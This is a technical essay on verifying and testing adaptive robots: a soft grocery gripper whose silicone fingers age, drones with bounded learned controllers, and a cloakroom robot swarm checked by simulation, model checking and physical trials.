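Abidi and Cianchetti also warn of a whiplash effect. When a slow soft arm with a weight at its tip hits an obstacle, the free end swings round the point of contact. They calculate that halving the radius of the swing doubles the speed of the tip. This is true of a weight reeled in towards the centre of its circle, but the arm's collision is more like a string catching on a peg, which increases the weight's angular speed but not its linear speed. The tip can still speed up, because the motor keeps driving the arm and because the bent part springs back when it slips free. They propose a speed limit based on the arm's stiffness, which is sensible in either case.

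Crushing is a weaker objection. Abeywickrama and colleagues list it as a hazard of soft robots and recommend keeping people out of the robot's working area, but they cite Abidi and Cianchetti, who think crushing is unlikely.

According to *Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2025), the risk of injury returns as soft arms become faster, lift more and include rigid parts. MIT's *New control system teaches soft robots the art of staying safe* adds that small bends or twists can produce unpredictable forces. In *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions*, Dickson, Pacheco Garcia and colleagues (2025) point out that these forces depend on the control system as well as the material. Their controller corrects the arm's normal commands to keep its tip within a region that they calculated to be safe.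 It limited contact forces on a real pneumatic arm. The calculation relies on a model of the arm, so it becomes less reliable as the silicone ages.

In a blunt collision at low speed and low pressure, a light soft robot should hurt a person less than a rigid robot doing the same job. But a soft gripper can still crush a raspberry with a force that a person would hardly notice.

Physical limits also reduce what the gripper can lift. Suppose the air supply limits each finger to a pressing force of 2 N, and friction is half the pressing force. The two fingers can then hold about 2 N by friction alone, the weight of a 200 g item. This is plenty for an egg but too little for a jar of jam, unless the fingers curl underneath it. Limiting the air pressure also does not keep the maximum force constant, because silicone softens after its first stretch (the Mullins effect). A pressure that suits a new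 finger may be too high once the finger has been used.

### Sensors for a soft finger

One requirement for the grocery gripper is that each finger's curvature is proportional to its internal pressure. This makes the gripper predictable and ageing visible, because a pressure sensor and a camera can show when a finger bends more than it should for its pressure. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a test in which coloured pigments in the silicone help a camera track the bending.

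A sensor's position determines what it can check. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a force-torque sensor to detect collisions between the gripper and an item. If this sensor is in the robot's wrist, it cannot check the 2 N limit for an egg, because the forces from two fingers pressing on opposite sides cancel out there. The designer could put a sensor in each finger, but this adds a part that may stiffen the finger and can itself wear out. Alternatively, the gripper could regularly pick up a dummy egg with a force sensor inside, but this takes time away from picking groceries.

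### How much of a drone's controller may learn

One of the drones described earlier adjusted only 100 numbers in its network, while Ren and colleagues let learning change the whole controller. Even 100 numbers are too many to test exhaustively, because trying just three values of each would mean testing 3¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

The structure of the network matters more than the count. Suppose that a fixed part of the network turns the drone's state *x* into features φᵢ(*x*), each between −1 and 1. Learning changes only the weights *w*ᵢ, which combine these features into a correction *F* for unexpected forces in one direction:

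$$F(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x), \qquad |F(x)| \le \sum_i |w_i|$$

If the software keeps the sum of the absolute weights below 0.5 N, the drone can never learn a correction larger than that. The fixed features also limit how sharply the correction can change as the drone's speed or position changes. If a designer instead capped the output of a fully adaptable network at 0.5 N, the output might still jump between extremes for two almost identical states, and a tester could easily miss the jump. A bounded correction does not guarantee stable flight, which needs its own analysis and tests.

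The cap limits how large a disturbance the drone can offset. The 60 g weight that Ren and colleagues hung on their drone pulls down with 0.59 N, so a correction capped at 0.5 N could not fully offset it. Fixed features may also fail to represent a disturbance unlike any the designer considered, such as ice on the propellers. If the whole network can change, it has a better chance of learning to handle such a disturbance, but its behaviour afterwards is harder to predict.

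A robot's physical design can also limit harm. Smaller propellers would keep a drone's speed down whatever it learned, but would leave it less thrust to counter gusts.

### Keeping a way back

Recording versions takes little storage. A hundred weights take up less than a kilobyte, and 10,000 fit in a tenth of a megabyte. Jones and colleagues logged the ancestry and simulated score of every candidate tree, and the full text of each robot's best tree in every generation. A record for a swarm also has to show which robot ran which tree and when, since the robots may run different programs at the same time.

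Mousavi and colleagues propose a more ambitious "verified autonomy store" that would supply software components together with models, suitable environments and verification evidence. Automated tools would recheck the components as they evolved. In 2023 the store was still only a proposal.

Returning to an earlier version is harder than recording it. A drone can reload old weights instantly, but they may no longer suit its body. The drone that Ren and colleagues damaged would have flown badly again with its old weights. An earlier version is therefore safe only while the robot and its surroundings match the conditions in which that version passed its tests. When they don't, the drone needs a simple fallback controller. The gripper can return to an earlier state only if someone fits new fingers, so its operator should record how many times each finger has inflated.

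### The price in adaptability

All these choices restrict robots whose main attraction is that they adapt. This drawback is most serious for swarms. Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A Checklist for Safe Robot Swarms*, observe that a swarm's main benefits come from self-organisation, which engineers rarely use, and that this makes safe swarms hard to design. A swarm would lose most of those benefits if an engineer had to approve its every move in advance.

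Some restrictions, however, remove almost no useful behaviour. Cutting the evolved tree from 134 nodes to nine did not change the robots' behaviour, and a rule that keeps robots away from a fire exit prevents nothing that anybody wants them to do. Adaptability is also of little use in a robot that nobody is willing to use. *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025) reports that robot swarms have not yet been deployed commercially or industrially, although poor verifiability may be only one of the reasons.

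The objection holds when a robot meets something that its designer did not foresee. A cap on learning may prevent a correction that would have kept a drone in the air. Designers should therefore leave some margin in their limits and widen them as evidence accumulates. They can estimate how much a limit reduces performance by simulating the robot with and without it. Jones and colleagues always ran their swarm with the fixed collision avoidance, so their results do not show whether the swarm would have moved the frisbee faster without it.

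## Testing a robot swarm before release

To find out how a swarm behaves, engineers have to run or model the whole group. Trials with real robots give the most direct answer, but they cost so much that engineers can run only a few. Simulations are cheaper and leave out some of the physics. A mathematical model leaves out most of it, but software can search the model exhaustively. For the cloakroom swarm, Abeywickrama and colleagues combined all of these in what they call a corroborative approach:

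1. Engineers draw up a formal model, a mathematical description of the swarm that is precise enough for software to analyse.
2. They run a fast, simplified simulation many times.
3. They run a detailed simulation a few times, with gravity, friction, collisions and sensor noise.
4. They run real robots in an arena with the same layout.
5. They compare the results for the same requirement and look for the causes of any differences.

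The formal model comes first because it determines what the simulations must record. But the simulations supply the model's numbers, so they must run before anyone can analyse it.

### How software searches a model of the swarm

A state machine describes a robot as being in one of a few states and lists the possible moves between them. In a probabilistic state machine, each move has a probability. The cloakroom model has six states. A robot searches for a carrier, picks one up or drops one off, and each of these activities has a companion state in which the robot avoids an obstacle. At each time step, a searching robot has to avoid something with probability *P*ₐ. If its way is clear, it finds a carrier with probability *P*ₛ. The chances of its next move are therefore

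$$\text{avoid: } P_a \qquad \text{pick up: } (1-P_a)P_s \qquad \text{keep searching: } (1-P_a)(1-P_s)$$

With the invented values *P*ₐ = 0.2 and *P*ₛ = 0.1, they are 20%, 8% and 72%.

A model that follows every robot separately soon becomes too large. Five robots with six states each have 6⁵ = 7,776 possible combinations, and 50 robots have about 8 × 10³⁸. Because the robots are interchangeable, engineers can record only how many are in each state, a method called counting abstraction. Five robots then have 252 combinations and 50 robots about 3.5 million. But a count does not show where the robots are. "Two searching, three avoiding" could describe a swarm spread over the whole floor or one packed against the fire exit. The Bristol team therefore had to add the robots' positions relative to the exit separately, from the simulation data.

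In model checking, software examines every state that a model can reach and reports whether a stated property holds. If the property fails, the software can print a counterexample, which is a sequence of states that leads to the failure. Probabilistic model checking also calculates how likely an event is. The team used a program called PRISM and wrote about 55 properties, including this one:

$$P_{=?}\,[\,F^{\le T}\ \textit{fire exit blocked}\,]$$

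*P*=? stands for the probability to be calculated, *F* means "at some point in the future", and ≤*T* sets a deadline. The property is therefore a query for the probability that a robot blocks the fire exit within *T* time steps. The search is exhaustive for the model, but its result applies to real robots only as far as the model resembles them.

### Five robots and a fire exit

The team tested five robots and three carriers in a square arena 3.7 metres wide. The robots started at random positions in the delivery area along the right-hand wall. The fire exit was in the opposite corner, behind a forbidden red zone of 85 by 185 cm with an amber buffer zone 50 cm wide around it. Robots were not allowed to enter the red zone, and no more than one at a time was allowed to enter the amber zone.

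Each run lasted 200 seconds. The team ran the fast simulation 1,000 times and the detailed one ten times, then carried out five physical trials. The detailed simulation used the same control code as the real robots. Cameras around the arena tracked reflective markers on the robots, so faults in the robots' own sensors could not distort the record.

To build the formal model, the team averaged the simulation runs and took one sample per second, which gave 200 time steps. The team then sorted the probability of each robot state into five levels and marked the seconds in which a robot was in the red or amber zone.

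Robots blocked the fire exit at every level of testing. In the model built from the fast simulation, PRISM found a counterexample in which a robot was in the red zone at time step 11, or about 11 seconds. In the physical trials, a robot was in the red zone for an average of 73 of the 200 seconds, compared with 46 in the detailed simulation. More than one robot was in the amber zone for 44 seconds in the trials, compared with 11 in the detailed simulation.

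The modelling also revealed two unexpected problems. In the fast simulation, the robots spent more time avoiding each other and the walls than working. The team warned that this could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving but get nothing done, and planned to add random time limits to the avoidance states. The simulated robots at first had no separate state for delivery and went straight from picking up a carrier to searching for the next. The verification engineers noticed this, and the designers added a delivery state.

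### What the agreement proves

A single run with a robot in the red zone shows that the swarm breaks a rule against ever entering it, so the physical trials alone would have shown the fault. The agreement of the simulations is still useful, because a developer could have used them to find this fault before running any physical trials.

The fault was easy to find, though, because the robots roamed at random and their program neither kept them away from the exit nor responded to the tape marking it. The red zone covers about 11% of the floor. If five robots wandered independently and evenly over the arena, at least one would be in the zone about 46% of the time, or 91 seconds out of 200. With the real robots, which started on the far side, the figure was 73 seconds. The study's methods can therefore detect a frequent and predictable violation, but a swarm that jams once in a thousand runs would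 be a much harder test.

The formal model adds little to the evidence on the fire exit. For the detailed simulation, PRISM counted 46 time steps out of 200 with a robot in the red zone. The team reports the same average, 46 seconds, for the ten simulated runs, so anyone could have obtained the figure by counting seconds in the data. Because the team built the model from the simulations, any error in the simulations carries over to the model, and the model cannot be used to check them.

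Averaging also hides bad runs, as it would have in the simulations by Kuckling and colleagues. If all five robots jammed in front of the exit in one of the 1,000 fast runs, the averages would barely change, so even an exhaustive search of the averaged model might miss the jam. A better model would keep the runs separate, or use them to estimate the probabilities of a robot's moves and have the software explore the combinations.

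The detailed simulation also showed the robots blocking the exit for less time than the physical trials did. The time in the red zone was 37% lower, and the time with several robots in the amber zone was only a quarter as long. Some of the difference may be chance. Abeywickrama and colleagues expect individual trials to differ because the robots roam randomly, and they consider it too expensive to run enough physical trials to settle the question. Some may also come from the tracking, because the cameras lost sight of robots, for instance when they were under carriers. The cameras recorded positions for only 79% to 90% of the time, with one gap of 22.8 seconds. The team used the nearest available sample for each second, so a robot that disappeared in the red zone could be counted as there after it had left.

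The amber figures need particular caution. The team counted any robot in the red zone as also being in the amber zone when preparing the simulation data. In the detailed simulation, the times with one robot in the amber zone (31 seconds) and with more than one (11 seconds) should therefore add up to at least the 46 seconds in the red zone, but they total 42 seconds.

After finding the fault, the team proposed placing a Bluetooth beacon at the exit and programming the robots to avoid it. Showing that this works takes far more testing than showing that the original swarm failed. After five physical runs without a blockage, the team could say with 95% confidence only that robots block the exit in no more than 45% of runs. Bringing that figure below 1% would take 299 runs without a blockage, or about 17 hours of running time, not counting setup. Even 1% is a poor result for a fire exit, because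 a five-hour event contains 90 periods of 200 seconds, and a 1% chance in each gives about a 60% chance of at least one blockage.

Simulation has to supply most of the evidence that a swarm is safe, and engineers have to use physical trials to check how far they can trust the simulator. They learn more about the simulator from five trials if they predict each result and its expected spread beforehand than if they compare averages afterwards.

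### Proofs for a fixed number of robots

Other researchers have tried to prove properties of a swarm from its robots' rules, without simulation data. In *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (2005), Winfield, Sa and colleagues proposed using temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "always" and "eventually", to specify how a wirelessly connected swarm should behave. Such a specification states unambiguously what the designers want, so later proofs can try to show that the swarm meets it.

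Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) then applied model checking to the alpha algorithm, a set of rules meant to keep such a swarm together. A robot drives forward as long as it has enough others within radio range. If it has too few, it turns round and drives back until it has enough again, then turns left or right at random and carries on. Every robot should keep regaining contact however long the swarm runs, but with three robots this can fail. Suppose two set off east and one west. The two stay in contact and keep going, while the third turns round and follows them at the same speed, so it never catches up. A simulation might need many runs to produce this sequence, but an exhaustive search is certain to find it if the model contains it.

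The guarantee applies only to the number of robots in the model, and that number is small. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) reports that checking models that stay close to each robot's real controller was feasible for fewer than four robots. Konur, Dixon and Fisher (2012) used a counting abstraction and the PRISM model checker to check larger groups. Their example, a foraging swarm, is included in the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019). The Bristol team adapted its cloakroom model from Konur, Dixon and Fisher's work. The result is a probability for the group, and its accuracy depends on the probabilities that the engineers put in.

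Schupp and colleagues object that most of these models leave out continuous movement, which may produce unexpected group behaviour. They instead use hybrid automata, which combine a robot's discrete states with quantities that vary smoothly, such as position and speed. Software then calculates a region containing every state the modelled swarm could reach within a set time. If the region contains no dangerous state, the model is safe for that time. The software deliberately makes the region too large, so any dangerous state it contains may be one the swarm can't reach. The model also grows exponentially with the number of robots, so the added realism makes large swarms even harder to analyse.

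### Proofs for every number of robots

The operator of a cloakroom swarm chooses how many robots to send out, so a proof for three robots does not help much, and checking each larger number in turn would never end. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, look instead for a cutoff, a number of robots for which checking whether a property holds or fails also gives the answer for every larger swarm.

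*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (2015) describes how to find a cutoff, a swarm size at which checking a property is enough to establish whether it holds for all larger swarms. The software follows one or a few robots individually and merges the others into a single abstract robot, which records which states are occupied but not by how many robots, so its size does not depend on the size of the swarm. If the property holds in this abstract model, it holds for swarms of every size. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the model may allow behaviour that no actual swarm can produce. The software then looks for a cutoff by trying larger and larger concrete swarms until one can reproduce all the relevant behaviour of the abstract model.

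For the alpha algorithm on a five-by-five grid, the cutoff was three. The software took about nine minutes to establish this and 15 seconds to check a swarm of three, which failed. The algorithm therefore fails for every swarm of three or more robots. When the researchers tried to check a swarm of seven directly, the software timed out.

This conclusion is much stronger than any a simulation can give, but it rests on strict assumptions. All robots are identical and move in step on a finite grid whose opposite edges join, so a robot that leaves on the right comes back on the left. The model has no collision avoidance, and several robots may occupy the same square, so a swarm can never jam. The proof would therefore leave out the main hazard in the cloakroom, where a rise in the number of robots is dangerous mainly because they get in each other's way.

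The search for a cutoff may also never end, because some swarms have none. No procedure can decide the general problem for every swarm. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) show that timing matters for robots that move between positions on a ring of any size. If the robots all act in step, an algorithm can always decide whether a safety property holds. If they act at different times, as real cloakroom robots do, no algorithm can do so in general, although one exists for a particular class of robot programs.

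A less demanding option is to look for an emergence threshold, a number of robots at and above which a property always holds, even if it fails in smaller swarms. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), Kouvaros and Lomuscio give a procedure for this. It always finishes, because it calculates a number beyond which extra robots cannot change the answer for that property. For the beta algorithm, another set of rules for gathering robots, that number is 16 on the same size of grid. They conclude that no swarm of 16 or more robots is guaranteed to settle into one permanent cluster. But they had not yet implemented the procedure, and although they write that a model checker "would return false" for 16 robots, they do not report running one. Their other tool timed out at seven robots, so the method's practical value depends on whether software can check swarms as large as the method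 requires.

Lomuscio and Pirovano extended this work to robots that behave probabilistically. Their 2018 paper, *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, addresses properties with a deadline and tests the method on an algorithm in which simulated ants cover an area. The method suits requirements such as "a robot returns the jacket within ten minutes with 99% probability". The problem is undecidable again for a broader range of properties, and *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* offers only a procedure that sometimes gives no answer.

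| Work | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | A property holds, or fails, in every run of the model | A few robots that move in step |
| Konur and colleagues | The probability of an event in a swarm of a stated size | Interchangeable robots and correct input probabilities |
| Kouvaros and Lomuscio, cutoff | One answer for every swarm from a certain size upwards | Identical robots, a finite grid, no collision avoidance; a cutoff exists |
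| Kouvaros and Lomuscio, emergence threshold | A property holds from a certain size upwards, or does not | Identical robots that act in step; software can check a swarm of that size |
| Abeywickrama and colleagues | No proof; evidence from several sources on one arena and one swarm size | The simulators resemble the real swarm |

A cloakroom operator can best use these proofs to reject bad rules early. If a swarm's rules fail in an idealised world without collisions or radio faults, they probably will not work on a real floor either. Rules that succeed there still need further testing, starting with simulation.

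### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research still leaves a gap between what is proved and how real swarms behave. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025), a survey, reports growing use of probabilistic verification and of methods that generate controllers automatically, but leaves systems of several robots to a later version. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes the same shift in robotics, from checking a finished controller to specifying the desired behaviour and having software construct a controller that meets it. Abeywickrama and colleagues want to construct swarm controllers this way, though they expect changing surroundings to make it difficult. *Towards a Formal Specification for Self-organized Shape Formation in Swarm Robotics* (2025) defines the states and events of robots that arrange themselves into a shape, which is groundwork for a proof.

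There is still little evidence from physical tests of swarms. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) surveyed 330 recent papers on controlling, verifying or managing swarms in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and 1% used more than three drones outdoors. Their own tests involved 140 drone flights, including six flights of an eight-drone swarm.

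One team's method does part of the verification during flight. Each drone repeatedly calculates a box containing every position and speed it could reach in the next four seconds, and broadcasts it. If another drone's box overlaps its own, it takes avoiding action. Each check takes about half a second, mostly for broadcasting. The team's first program was too slow, and a version with central control was too unreliable because of the drones' small radios. A simulator with instant, perfect communication would have revealed neither problem, so tests of any swarm that depends on radio have to include its real radios.

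### When robots join, leave or are replaced

The Bristol trials used five robots and three carriers on 13.7 square metres, or about 0.6 objects per square metre. The cloakroom requirements allow up to four per square metre, nearly seven times as many. Even a perfect result in these trials would not justify filling the floor to the permitted density. Before release, engineers should test every swarm size the operator may choose. They can use the fast simulation for all of them, provided they look at the worst runs as well as the average. They can then limit the detailed simulations and physical trials to the sizes at which some runs begin to jam.

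An operator who later goes beyond that range needs to retest everything that depends on crowding, such as collisions, stationary robots, blocked exits and delivery times. Tests of a single robot's brakes or battery remain valid. Even one extra robot can matter, as in Kouvaros and Lomuscio's hypothetical case of simple rules that keep ten flying robots in formation but fail with eleven. Drones that exchange boxes using the method of Phillips and colleagues also need a new test of radio traffic. Each drone in a swarm of eight receives seven boxes per cycle, or 56 in all, and the total rises to 240 in a swarm of sixteen.

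Removing robots from a swarm reduces crowding, but some group behaviour needs a minimum number of robots, so the tests should include the smallest swarm that the operator may run. Robots can also stop working during a run. The cutoff method of Kouvaros and Lomuscio allows a robot to become inactive while the others continue, but on their grid an inactive robot obstructs nothing. In a cloakroom, a robot with a flat battery stays on the floor as an obstacle, possibly under a guest's jacket and in front of the exit. Engineers should therefore also switch off robots at awkward places during the trials.

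A replacement robot of the same type, with the same software, needs only the checks that any new unit gets. A robot of a different type breaks the assumption that all the robots are identical, which both the counting abstraction and the cutoff proofs require. Verifying in stages can limit the new work. *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* describes two projects, on large swarms of simple robots and small swarms of sea vessels, in which engineers first verified each vehicle's design and then the swarm as a combination of the individual specifications. If a new robot meets the old specification, a proof that relied only on that specification still holds.

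The results of simulations and trials depend on much more about the robots than the specification covers. A new model with a wider turning circle or a narrower camera view may meet every written requirement and still get stuck where the old one would have got past. The operator will probably replace the robots a few at a time, so the new trials have to cover mixed groups of old and new robots, in the proportions that will occur in the cloakroom.

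## Testing a soft robot whose material ages

A whole soft gripper fits on a test bench, so it is much cheaper to test than a swarm. A rig can inflate the fingers day and night, unattended. But each inflation changes the silicone a little, so testers also have to plan for the fingers' age.

### How a silicone finger drifts

The gripper's controller sets an air pressure and relies on each finger to bend by a known amount and press with a known force. Ageing changes this relation, starting with the Mullins effect, in which the material softens after its first large stretch. In *Probing local nonlinear viscoelastic properties in soft materials* (2020), researchers found that the response changed markedly between the first and second load cycles but then stayed the same, provided they stretched the material no further than before. They therefore preloaded each sample before measuring it. A gripper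 tester should likewise preload the fingers, using the highest pressure they will meet in service. If a faulty valve later overinflates a finger, it may soften again, and the tester has to repeat the measurements.

Whole actuators take longer to settle. For *Endurance tests for a fabric_reinforced inflatable soft actuator* (2023), Bui, Prugh and colleagues made ten silicone actuators in one mould and cycled them between 6.9 and 20.7 kilopascals, six for up to 640 cycles and four for up to 1,280. Most of the actuators' tips travelled further as the silicone softened, and the team judged that this phase ended at about 160 cycles. That figure is rough, because the team compared only five cycles from each actuator's life, and 160 is a quarter of 640. Later drift followed no common pattern. At a given pressure, a softened finger bends further and presses harder on an egg, because less of the pressure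 goes into stretching its walls.

Rest also affected how far the actuators moved. Whenever one started again after standing still, its first movement was shorter than the next ones. A grocery gripper that behaved the same way might drop the first item after every break.

Libby and colleagues saw creep, a slow extra bending, at high constant pressure. Creep matters most during a long hold. The grocery gripper is limited to 0.03 m/s when carrying items, so it needs about 17 seconds to move a strawberry half a metre. A creeping finger would tighten its grip during that time.

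Hysteresis means a finger's position at a given pressure depends on whether the pressure is rising or falling. In the actuators that Bui and colleagues tested, the rising-pressure and falling-pressure paths were 4.3 mm apart on average. Those actuators were much larger than a gripper finger, but the fingertip limit for a raspberry is only 1 mm. The wall material also showed more hysteresis when the team stretched samples faster, so a tester should inflate the fingers at their working speed.

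In fatigue, small cracks grow until a wall tears. In the simulation by Libby and colleagues, stress was highest in the upper part of the internal walls between air chambers, where an outside camera cannot see damage. A crack that reaches the surface, or a seam that opens, causes a leak. One of the ten actuators stopped moving because of a leak about three quarters of the way through its run. A pump can make up for a smaller leak and keep the pressure reading normal, so testers should also record air flow. *Real-time Puncture Detection and Recovery for Pneumatic Soft Actuators* (Deshpande, Cheng and Hester, 2026) demonstrated a way to maintain an actuator's force after a puncture. If the gripper has such a function, testers should deliberately puncture some fingers to check it.

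Temperature changes both the silicone and the air inside it. Suppose a finger holds air at 25 kilopascals above atmospheric pressure, its valve is closed, and it warms from 5 °C to 25 °C. If its volume stayed constant, the pressure would rise to about 34 kilopascals, above the gripper's limit of 28. A real finger would expand and bend more, so the pressure would rise less.

A soft robot's built-in sensors may drift as its body ages, though *Magnetic Tactile-Driven Soft Actuator for Intelligent Grasping and Firmness Evaluation* found no sensor drift before its actuators broke. A tester who relies on a built-in sensor should compare it with a camera from time to time. Otherwise, the tester will mistake sensor drift for ageing in the finger.

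### A test plan for the gripper

Abeywickrama and colleagues match the gripper's requirements to several kinds of test. Unit tests examine one finger alone. The tester preloads the finger, raises the pressure in steps, waits and measures the curvature from camera images at each step, then lowers the pressure by the same steps. *Robust Silicone Pour Casting and Sensor Embedding Procedures for Soft Robotic Actuators* (2026) used steps of 0.5 psi and found a smooth, repeatable relation between pressure and angle. The grocery gripper works only between 3 and 4 psi, so steps of 0.5 psi would give three points, too few to judge whether curvature is proportional to pressure. Steps of 0.1 psi would give eleven. The tester should repeat the series at several ages and keep the curves as the baseline for later checks.

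Edge-case tests examine the limits of use. Abeywickrama and colleagues assign them to one requirement, that the gripper keep hold of an item while moving at up to 0.03 m/s and 0.15 m/s². This is a mild test, because that acceleration adds a force of only 1.5% of the item's weight. Harder cases include the first grasp after a long rest, an item that takes up 95% of the opening between the fingers, and a crate straight from the cold store. Edge-case tests should also cover awkward orientations, because the team requires the gripper to cope with them but lists no method for checking that it does.

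To test repeated grasps, the team divides groceries into four classes: soft and fragile (strawberries, cake), soft and robust (sponges), hard and fragile (eggs, light bulbs), and hard and robust (plastic spoons). The gripper must hold an item for at least ten seconds in 95% of attempts. Life-cycle tests then repeat these measurements as the fingers wear.

### How many grasps are enough

If a gripper succeeds in exactly 95% of grasps, the chance of *n* successes in a row is 0.95ⁿ. To claim at least 95% success with 95% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

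$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

So 59 grasps without a failure are enough. But this short test often fails a good gripper. One that truly succeeds 98% of the time has only a 30% chance of passing. A longer test that tolerates a few failures gives the same confidence and treats good grippers more fairly:

| Failures allowed | Grasps needed | Chance that a 98% gripper passes |
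|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

Each item class needs its own series, because success with sponges is not evidence of success with strawberries. Four classes therefore take at least 236 grasps. The calculation also assumes that the gripper stays the same throughout. If its fingers settled as slowly as Bui and colleagues' actuators may have, all 59 grasps in a series could fall within the softening phase, and the result would describe the fingers only as they were before they settled.

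The limit on extra drops over 100 hours is harder to test, whether its 5% means percentage points or a relative rise. To compare new fingers with worn ones, the tester needs this many grasps with each:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two drop rates and *p̄* is their average. The *z* values are again 1.96 and 0.84. If new fingers drop 5% of items, detecting a rise to 10% in worn fingers takes about 435 grasps with each type. Detecting a rise to 5.25% takes about 122,000 with each.

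At an assumed 30 seconds per pick, 122,000 grasps take about 1,000 hours, ten times the period that the requirement covers, so a new finger would age long before the tester had finished measuring it. Even the 435 grasps should come from several grippers, for instance 44 on each of ten, so that none ages much during the measurement.

A test that detects no rise in drops does not show that there was none, so a requirement that sets a ceiling on the rise needs a test in which the maker has to show that the rise is below it. If the fingers do not deteriorate at all, 235 grasps with new fingers and 235 with worn ones give an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the drop rate rose by less than five percentage points. Showing that it rose by less than 5% of its original value would still take about 94,000 grasps with each set of fingers. The requirement should therefore set the ceiling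 in percentage points.

Testers need far fewer test grasps if they measure the fingers directly. If repeated measurements of curvature at one pressure agree to within 1%, a few are enough to detect a 5% drift. The tester then has to find out, once, how much drift makes the gripper start dropping or crushing objects.

### How long soft fingers last

At 30 seconds per pick, 100 hours of work is 12,000 picks, more than many soft actuators survive. *Photothermomechanicaly Efficient, Low-Cost, High-Cycle-Life, Hybrid MXene-Polymer Actuators* (2025) cites a review in which "low" durability means failure within a few hundred cycles and "good" durability means withstanding 5,000. At this pace, an actuator with "good" durability can be counted on for only about 42 hours. A printed finger in *Biomimetic Self‐Reconfigurable Soft Gripper for Cross‐Scale, Multi‐Particle, and High‐Load Multifunctional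 Manipulation* completed 2,000 vacuum cycles, or about 17 hours of picking, without obvious loss of performance. Actuators can last much longer when the material stretches less. Bui and colleagues cite a silicone muscle that reached 229,000 cycles with strains below 50%.

Wong, Luo and Scharff (2026), in *Durability of Soft Pneumatic Actuators*, contrast this with conventional actuators, which can often run continuously for five to ten years. They find that many studies of soft actuators do not test durability and that the rest use widely differing methods. They propose a standard protocol. Until laboratories adopt one, the lifetime reported in a paper is a poor guide to how long a different finger will last under a different load.

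Inflatable parts can fail much sooner at higher pressure. In *Flexible Morphing Aerial Robot with Inflatable Structure for Perching-based Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), an inflatable joint lasted 289 cycles on average at a threshold of 50 kilopascals and 2,144 at 40, more than seven times as long. This ratio is too uncertain to use for predicting a finger's normal lifetime from a shorter test at high pressure. Each average comes from only three trials, and slow feedback to the pump let the pressure overshoot by up to 10 kilopascals. Excess pressure may also tear a finger that would otherwise have softened slowly, so the shorter test could measure the wrong kind of failure.

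Automating the tests is a safer way to save time. The robot in *A Robotic Testing Platform for Pipelined Discovery of Resilient Soft Actuators* (2026) runs lifetime tests on several actuators at once and records their movement and force. It tests actuators driven by voltage, but a similar rig could test inflatable fingers.

The number of fingers matters as much as the number of cycles. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of fingers survive 100 hours, the maker has to run 59 of them for that long without a failure, by the same calculation as for grasps. Bui and colleagues had one failure among ten actuators within 640 cycles. With a sample that small, the true share of early failures could be as high as 39%. They also inflated the actuators until they burst, at pressures between 37.1 and 41.2 kilopascals. The leaky one burst at the lowest pressure, but this was only about 10% below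 the highest, so a maker who tested only burst pressure could easily have missed the defect.

### Fingers made from old fingers

In *ReRobot*, Partridge, Chen and colleagues (2022) developed the recycling method used for the gripper's silicone. They ground old and broken soft actuators into granules of up to 3 mm, mixed them into fresh silicone and moulded new actuators, including a bladder and a gripper. As the recycled share rose, the material failed at lower stress and strain, but its elasticity stayed close to that of new silicone. Nguyen and Seibel (2022) studied a similar way to reuse three common soft-robot materials, as powder.

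This combination can mislead a tester, because a recycled finger should bend much like a new one at the same pressure, so it can pass the unit test and still tear sooner. Only burst and life-cycle tests on recycled fingers would reveal the difference. Granule size is another reason to run these tests. The grocery gripper uses granules of 1 to 2 mm in a finger 6 mm thick, with even thinner chamber walls, so a single badly bonded granule could weaken a wall.

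Partridge and colleagues propose moving the material to a lower-risk use with each round of recycling. A finger that handles eggs might next become one that handles sponges. This is sensible for strength, but the risk also depends on what the silicone touches. Abeywickrama and colleagues raise the concern that degraded material may shed particles into food, so a weak finger would still be a poor choice for picking unwrapped bread. The maker also has to record how many times each batch has been recycled, since the loss measured after one round may not hold after three.

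### Is a healed finger the finger that passed?

Some new materials close their own cuts. In *Self‐Healing and Reprocessable Soft Robots Using 3D Digital Light Printing*, Yuan, Qin and colleagues (2025) printed a gripper and a crawling robot from a rubber whose molecular links can break and re-form. They punctured the gripper, cut the crawler in half and left both at room temperature for 24 hours. The gripper recovered 94.5% of its performance and the crawler 87.5%, averaged over static and dynamic tests. An earlier material needed 14 days at room temperature to recover 97%.

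Although 94.5% is impressive for a demonstration, it may be too little for the grocery gripper. A healed finger that bent 5.5% less at the same pressure would fall outside the 2% tolerance on its curve. More pressure would restore the curve but put more load on the healed spot. Yuan and colleagues also ran their robots at no more than 16 kilopascals, whereas the grocery gripper starts at 21.

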